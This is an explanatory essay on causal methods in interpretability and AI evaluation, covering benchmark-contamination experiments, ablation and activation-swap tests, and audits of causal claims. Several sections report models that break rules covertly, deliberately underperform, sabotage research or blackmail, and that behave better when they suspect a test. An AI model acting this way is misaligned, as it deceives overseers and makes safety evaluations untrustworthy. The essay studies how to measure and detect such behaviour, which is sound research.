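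A large d is not specific to preconditions either. If Y equalled X for every model, the half of the plot above the line would be empty, and d would be about 0.5. The lower right corner is more informative here, because models with high X and low Y can exist if X is only a precondition, but not if X fixes Y. An empty upper left corner can also result from a common cause, such as model size. If small models fail both tests for separate reasons, no small model will have a high Y, even though changing X would not affect Y.

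### Giving some models the answers

The association between contamination and test scores is especially hard to interpret. Models may do better on test questions that appeared in their training data, but those questions may also be older, easier or more widely discussed. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) made exposure a variable that the experimenter assigns.

Each of 2,048 tasks requires a short database query or Python program with one value missing. The model sees four plausible values and a key, and a private register determines which value belongs to the key. Nothing in the task reveals the answer. Before using a task, Singh ran it with each of the four values and kept it only if one value passed every hidden check and the other three each failed at least a quarter of them.

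Singh then trained pairs of adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. Adapter A learned the register entries for half of the tasks and adapter B those for the other half. Every task therefore has an exposed and an unexposed result, and the effect is the average difference between them:

effect = average over tasks of (accuracy with the adapter that saw the entry − accuracy with the adapter that did not)

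Both sides of the comparison had the same amount of training and the same background material, and each task serves as its own control. Comparing an adapted model with the original would have mixed the effect of exposure with the other effects of the extra training.

| Model and type of task | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect | Effect after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 points | +3.2 points |
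| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 points | +7.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 points | +10.3 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 points | +4.1 points |

All four effects were clearly different from zero. Rewording barely reduced them, and changes to the structure of the database or program still left effects of 2.8 to 5.6 points. Paraphrasing a leaked benchmark's questions would therefore not make its scores trustworthy.

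The unexposed scores are 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four values. This confirms that the answers could not be worked out without exposure, and that training on one half of the tasks did not raise scores on the other. If an exposed model had learned a share m of the answers and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be m + (1 − m)/4. Under this assumption, the results correspond to m between 4% and 14%, although each entry appeared 64 times in training.

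For the same reason, the effects cannot be used to correct scores on a real benchmark. A model can solve many real test questions without having seen them, and exposure cannot raise its score on those. On other questions, a half-remembered solution might help more than a bare register entry does.

Singh attributes the differences between the four effects to the models and types of task, but the settings also differed. The largest effect came with the most random sampling and the strongest adapter setting, so the table cannot show that Gemma is more sensitive to leaked database answers than Mistral. Every adapter also used the same random seed, and the margins of error do not include variation between training runs.

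### When a model suspects a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test, and the model may behave better as a result.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Training against such behaviour reduced its rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often showed awareness of being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduces covert actions. They could not rule out that it accounts for part of the improvement.

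To see how that could happen, suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 15% of the others (these numbers are invented).

| | Runs with suspicion | Covert actions overall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 12.4% |
| After training | 80% | 4.6% |

The training has cut covert actions in the test by nearly two thirds without changing how the model behaves when it suspects a test or when it doesn't. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, its rate of covert actions would stay close to 15%.

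Researchers can check this explanation against the untrained model's behavior. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates with and without suspicion, so it cannot fall below the lower of the two. Suspicion alone can therefore explain a rate of 0.4% only if the untrained model acted covertly in at most 0.4% of the runs in which it suspected a test. If it did so more often, the training must have changed something else as well.

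#### Changing the suspicion

Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can show only that suspicion and behaviour are associated. A clumsy scenario may both arouse suspicion and give the model little reason to misbehave, in which case suspicion would be correlated with good behaviour without causing it. To test whether suspicion affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change the suspicion while keeping the scenario the same.

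The simplest way to change whether a model believes it is being tested is to add a sentence to the prompt saying that the situation is a test, or that it is real. The model may not believe the sentence, or may take it as a hint about how to behave, so the experiment needs a control prompt with an irrelevant sentence of similar length and a check that the model's stated beliefs have shifted. Editing the model's reasoning targets the belief more directly, but Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences can have far less effect than ones the model produces itself. Researchers can also push the model's activations along a direction associated with suspicion, with random directions of the same size as a control, as in Cox and colleagues' experiment on early answers.

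All these designs estimate how suspicion affects a model's behaviour within a test scenario. The rate of bad behaviour in real use also depends on how often suspicion arises there.

#### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tests whether models sabotage research, distinguishes two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The task itself may look contrived wherever it appears, for example because the stakes are very high, or the environment, such as the software that runs the test, may raise suspicion. To separate the two, the study collects records of models in deployment and compares suspicion there with suspicion in the evaluation.

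The distinction matters because suspicion from the task need not invalidate a test. If real users would bring the model the same tasks, it would be just as suspicious of them, and its behaviour in the test would still be representative. Suspicion from the environment is a problem, because it disappears when the test ends. Some invented rates of suspicion illustrate the comparison:

| | In deployment | In the evaluation |
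|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 2% | 5% |
| High-stakes task | 40% | 45% |

The environment adds only 5 points of the 45%, and the task accounts for most of the rest. The 45% would worry someone who looked only at the evaluation.

The lower left cell is hard to fill in because, as the case study points out, models probably do not yet do many of the high-stakes tasks that evaluators care about most. Without deployment records for those tasks, researchers have to assume that the environment adds about as much suspicion to high-stakes tasks as to routine work. The 40% also might not last, because once models did such work regularly and later models learned this from their training data, the same request might no longer look like a test.

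## How to tell a precondition from the cause that decides the outcome

Suppose a researcher removes X, which may be a component of a model or an ingredient of its training, and behaviour Y disappears. At least five explanations fit that result:

- **Damage from the method:** whatever the researcher put in X's place upset the rest of the model, which might have managed without X.
- **A general precondition:** the model needs X for everything it does.
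- **A precondition of this task only:** Y needs X and other tasks don't, but X does not decide which answer the model gives.
- **An instructive cause:** the state of X decides the answer.
- **A need in training only:** the model needs X to learn Y, but not to do Y afterwards. This can explain the result only if the removal took place during training.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend stating which operation a component performs, then predicting what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged. The tests below apply that advice to the five explanations, starting with the removal itself because a faulty removal makes every later result hard to interpret.

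### Checking the removal

The easiest test is to change the replacement value. If setting X to zero abolishes Y but two other replacements leave Y intact, the zero value itself may have caused the loss. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I1 — Necessity*, a page from a website of standards for interpretability research, therefore requires harm under at least two ablation methods, measured on at least 30–50 prompts.

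If a component always outputs 5, replacing its output with the average changes nothing, so the researcher should also try another value, such as 10. If the model fails when the output is set to 0 but works at 10, the component is a precondition because later layers need some minimum input from it. If the model fails at both 0 and 10, any unfamiliar value disrupts the later layers, so the failure at 0 is only weak evidence that they lacked an input they needed.

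An ablation can also fail to remove its target. Researchers often test whether a model needs a concept by deleting the direction that a probe uses to read it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that this does not remove the information the probe read, so the result can't show whether the model needs the concept. It recommends training one new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe still works, the researcher has to remove more.

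The next step is to compare the ablation with matched controls. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran ten random controls for each of several ablations in three language models. In one, OLMo 1B, removing five selected attention heads lowered accuracy at continuing sequences such as the days of the week by 81 percentage points. But removing five random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The selected heads were in the first layer, where almost any damage spreads through the rest of the network.

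A single control can mislead too. For the Mary and John task in the same model, removing five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 32 points. An initial random control raised accuracy by 5 points, so Xu called the contrast essentially infinite. Over ten draws, the controls lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points. Removing the selected heads still lowered accuracy about five times as much, which is a strong result.

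Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the control into their measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The random parts match the circuit in number and type. If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the random parts and 20% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 20)/90, or 0.67.

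### Measuring unrelated tasks

A general precondition passes all of these tests. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* describes a bottleneck that is necessary for every computation passing through it but implements none of them in particular. Researchers can find one by removing X and measuring performance on tasks unrelated to Y.

Li and Subramani did this in five models with six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each task, they found the circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks that seemed to matter most. Most of these circuits were more necessary than random parts. Yet removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. With another circuit-finding method, the gap was 5.4 points. When they built the circuits from individual neurons instead, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

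In one Llama model, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. These blocks may do general processing that every task needs. But each block has thousands of neurons, so it could instead contain a separate mechanism for each task, and removing the block would destroy them all. The larger gaps for neurons are what we would expect if the mechanisms are separate. Before calling a large component a general precondition, a researcher should therefore repeat the test on its parts.

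Floor effects can spoil this comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) removed 75 circuits from Pythia models, and accuracy was then 0.0% in 69 cases and 0.44% in the other six. It found no difference in necessity between circuits for rare and common words, but with accuracy this close to zero, almost no difference could have appeared.

Accuracy can also hide an effect when it is near its maximum. In OLMoE, another of Xu's models, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name hardly changed how often the model chose the right name, but it cut that name's lead in raw score from 3.95 to 0.95. As in Huang's audit, a graded score avoids both problems if the intact model can do both tasks.

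Researchers should also say in advance what the removal should leave unchanged. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) tests features, or patterns of activation, that seem to signal grammatical errors. If they do, removing them should raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than removing an equal number of random features does, and should leave well-formed sentences almost unaffected.

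If the model can still do unrelated tasks after X is removed, X is not a general precondition, and the removal probably didn't cause widespread damage. X could still be either an instructive cause or a precondition for this task alone.

### Restoring and swapping

The next test is to restore X alone in a run where the behaviour has failed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, and proposes this restoring test to check for it. But the rest of the model is still running during the test, so X is not the only active component. *Mechanistic Validity* distinguishes a circuit that restores the behaviour in an otherwise intact model from one that produces it while everything outside the circuit is ablated. The second requirement is stricter. The published circuit for the Mary and John task kept about 87%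 of the correct name's lead over the other name when averages replaced the activations in the rest of the model.

If restoring a component's normal state in a failed run brings back the answer, the component can't be a precondition that had the same state in both runs, because restoring it would have changed nothing. But it could still be a switch that controls whether the model answers at all. Suppose the normal prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the failed run uses the same prompt with "don't answer" added. Restoring the switch could bring back "Paris" even if the switch carries no information about France.

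Swapping avoids the problem with the switch by using two inputs that both work. The researcher records the state of X on a prompt about Japan and puts it into the model's run on the prompt about France. Both prompts ask for a capital, so whatever the model needs in order to name capitals is present in both. If the answer changes to "Tokyo", the state of X decides which capital the model names. If it stays "Paris", X does not decide between those two answers, at least not alone. This is the same kind of test as turning the radio's dial instead of cutting it out.

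The result of each swap should be recorded as the original answer, the other input's answer, or neither. Many results of "neither" mean that the swap has broken something or mixed two incompatible states, so they are poor evidence that X is only a precondition.

### Varying X by degrees and training without it

The researcher can also change X gradually from its value for France to its value for Japan. If X is instructive, the log-odds of "Tokyo" against "Paris" should shift as X changes. If X is a precondition, the output should stay the same until X falls below the level the model needs, and then performance should drop sharply.

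Mechanistic Validity borrows this idea from dose–response curves in pharmacology. The doses should stay within the range of values that X takes on ordinary inputs. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, later components responded in proportion up to a full swap, but their response levelled off beyond it.

Training a new model from scratch without X comes last because it takes the most compute. If the new model still learns Y, then Y does not require X, and the first model had only come to rely on X. Continuing to train the finished model with X disabled takes less compute and resembles the second stage of the three-stage silencing test.

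If the original experiment removed X during training, the missing experiment is to train the model with X and then remove it. If Y survives, the model needed X only to learn Y. This works for an attention pattern or a component, but nobody can take a set of documents out of a finished model. For data, the closest equivalent is to stop using the documents partway through training and check whether Y lasts.

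### An example with two components

In this invented example, the target task is naming a country's capital and the control task is giving a word's opposite. "Removed" means the researcher replaced the component's output with its average over many kinds of prompt.

| | Capitals | Opposites |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% correct | 88% correct |
| A removed | 10% correct | 12% correct |
| B removed | 25% correct | 87% correct |
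| A swapped between two countries | Other country's capital in 3% of cases | Not tested |
| B swapped between two countries | Other country's capital in 80% of cases | Not tested |

**Intact model.** It can do both tasks, and both scores have about the same room to fall.

Removing A lowers accuracy by 80 points on capitals and 76 on opposites. These losses are nearly equal, so A is not specific to capitals, even though it looks more important than B on capitals alone. The possible explanations are that the removal method itself causes damage or that A is a general precondition. Mechanistic Validity counts any specificity score above 1.0 as a pass. If specificity is the ratio of the two losses, A passes with 1.05, which suggests that the threshold is too low.

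The table doesn't show which of the two candidate explanations for A is right, but the earlier tests can. Suppose that replacing A with zeros or with values from random prompts does about as much harm as replacing it with the average did, and that removing similar components from the same layers leaves both scores above 80%. Damage from the method is then an unlikely explanation.

Removing B lowers accuracy by 65 points on capitals and by 1 point on opposites, so B is not a general precondition. It may be either a precondition of the capitals task or an instructive cause. The model still gets 25% of the capitals right, which suggests that it has some other way of getting the answer.

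Swapping A shows that A does not carry the capital. If most of the other 97% of answers are the original capital, A's state on one prompt works equally well on another, as expected of a precondition. If most are nonsense, the swap has done damage, and the researcher has learned little about A's role.

When B is swapped, the answer follows B in 80% of cases. The intact model names only 90% of capitals correctly, so a swap could hardly do much better. This result rules out B being only a precondition for naming capitals.

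A is therefore a general precondition, given the extra checks, and B is an instructive cause. B might carry either the country or its capital. To find out, the researcher can ask the model for France's currency and insert B from a prompt about Japan's currency. If the model answers "yen", B probably carries the country. The researcher would need to retrain the model to test whether it could have learned capitals without A or B.

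### What would still mislead

Imagine a third component, C, that detects when the prompt asks for a capital. No other task uses it, so removing it could give the same scores as removing B: 25% on capitals and 87% on opposites. Swapping C between the France and Japan prompts would distinguish it from B, because the answers would stay the same. But swapping C between a question about France's capital and one about its currency might change the answer from "Paris" to "the euro", because C determines which question the model answers. C is instructive for the choice of question and a precondition for the choice of capital, so the right input for the swap depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

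Li and Subramani's addition circuit could include a component that is only a precondition for addition. Removing the parts of the circuit that weren't shared with another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Their ablations don't show whether those parts compute the sum or do something else that only addition needs, such as preparing the digits.

A cause that decides the outcome can look like a set of preconditions when it is spread over several components. Suppose two components each hold one digit of a two-digit code, in which 00 means Paris, 01 Rome, 10 Tokyo and 11 Cairo. Removing either component ruins the answers. Copying only the first digit from the Cairo prompt into the Paris prompt produces 10, so the model answers "Tokyo", which is the right answer to neither prompt. A researcher who counted only how often "Cairo" appeared would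 conclude that the first component does not affect the choice. Copying both digits would produce "Cairo" every time.

Backups cause the opposite problem, since each part can look unimportant when it is removed alone. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed two groups of heads that help with the Mary and John task. Removing one group raised accuracy by 7 points, removing the other lowered it by 33, and removing both lowered it by 53, with the model giving the wrong name the higher score on average. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice preparing a movement. After experimenters briefly silenced a motor area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but after they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover before the movement was due.

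The swap can also succeed through a pathway the model never otherwise uses, as in the dispute over interpretability illusions, so researchers should compare a partial swap with a swap of the whole activation. The result may also hold for only one model. Xu tested four tasks in three models and found that no two of the 12 combinations had both the same kind of head with the largest effect and a similar effect size.

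### Stating the assumptions

Many papers don't fully state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026), Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a validation metric in place of these assumptions, and three more did so partly. One such metric is the share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces. A high score shows that the circuit fits the behaviour, but another circuit might fit equally well. The two papers that kept validation and identification separate were both critiques of existing methods.

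Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the audit does not show how common the problem is. They then extended it to 30 papers with two coders, who saw only titles, abstracts and metadata such as the venue and year. An abstract cannot show whether the full text contains an assumptions section, so Lin and Liu are wrong to treat the absence of these sections from all 30 papers as a robust finding. The same limit applies to their count of papers that substitute a metric, and that count ranges from 19 to 26 depending on how they resolve disagreements between the coders.

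In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This finding is about how readers might interpret words such as "encodes". The researchers who made the claims may have meant something weaker.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper should:

1. state in its abstract whether it claims a cause or an association;
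2. name the identification strategy behind any causal claim;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change if it is wrong, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain what would happen to the conclusions if the assumptions failed.

They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to watch for this. The rule would help with several problems described here. For example, a researcher who had to write "this replacement removes only B's information about the country" would have a good reason to try another replacement.

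The rule alone would not stop anyone from mistaking a precondition for an instructive cause. In a frozen model, the effect of removing A on capitals is easy to identify, and a paper could state every assumption behind it correctly but still go wrong by using A to explain why the model outputs "Paris" and not "Tokyo". Joshi and colleagues' advice to state the estimand and the permitted interventions is more useful here, because "removing A lowers accuracy on capitals" and "changing B changes which capital the model names" are different estimands, and writing them out makes the difference easy to see.

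### Is a useful intervention enough?

Some researchers doubt that they need to identify a mechanism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue for judging interpretability by progress on concrete tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the activations, the rate was about 8%. They got the direction from a single pair of prompts and understood little of what was happening inside the model.

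The pragmatic view is right about many uses of ablation. Someone who only wants to stop a behaviour can remove a precondition just as well as an instructive cause, provided that nothing else of value depends on it. For example, some fire-suppression systems flood a room with inert gas, which works whatever would have started the fire. Removing component C would be a good way to stop the model naming capitals, but removing A would not, because that would ruin everything else. Choosing between them requires the test on unrelated tasks but not the swap.

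Joshi and colleagues object that an intervention that works on one task may fail on others, and that predicting when it will fail requires knowing why it works. They mention edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone paraphrases the question. Both sides also cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into simpler features. Nanda and colleagues had expected these probes to work better on unfamiliar data, but a test on a concrete task showed that they mostly did not. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training data had not determined which features would carry over. The two readings are compatible, since a practical test can reveal a failure that a theory of identification explains.

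The Claude example is harder for the pragmatic view because the researchers used the intervention to measure something. The 8% is evidence about how the model behaves outside tests only if subtracting the direction reduced its suspicion without otherwise making it behave worse. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. They also report that several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so interventions with the same visible effect on suspicion had different effects on behaviour. Choosing the direction that produced the most misbehaviour would bias the estimate upwards. The figure would be more credible if the researchers subtracted random directions of the same size, tried several strengths and checked behaviour unrelated to suspicion, none of which requires a full account of the mechanism.
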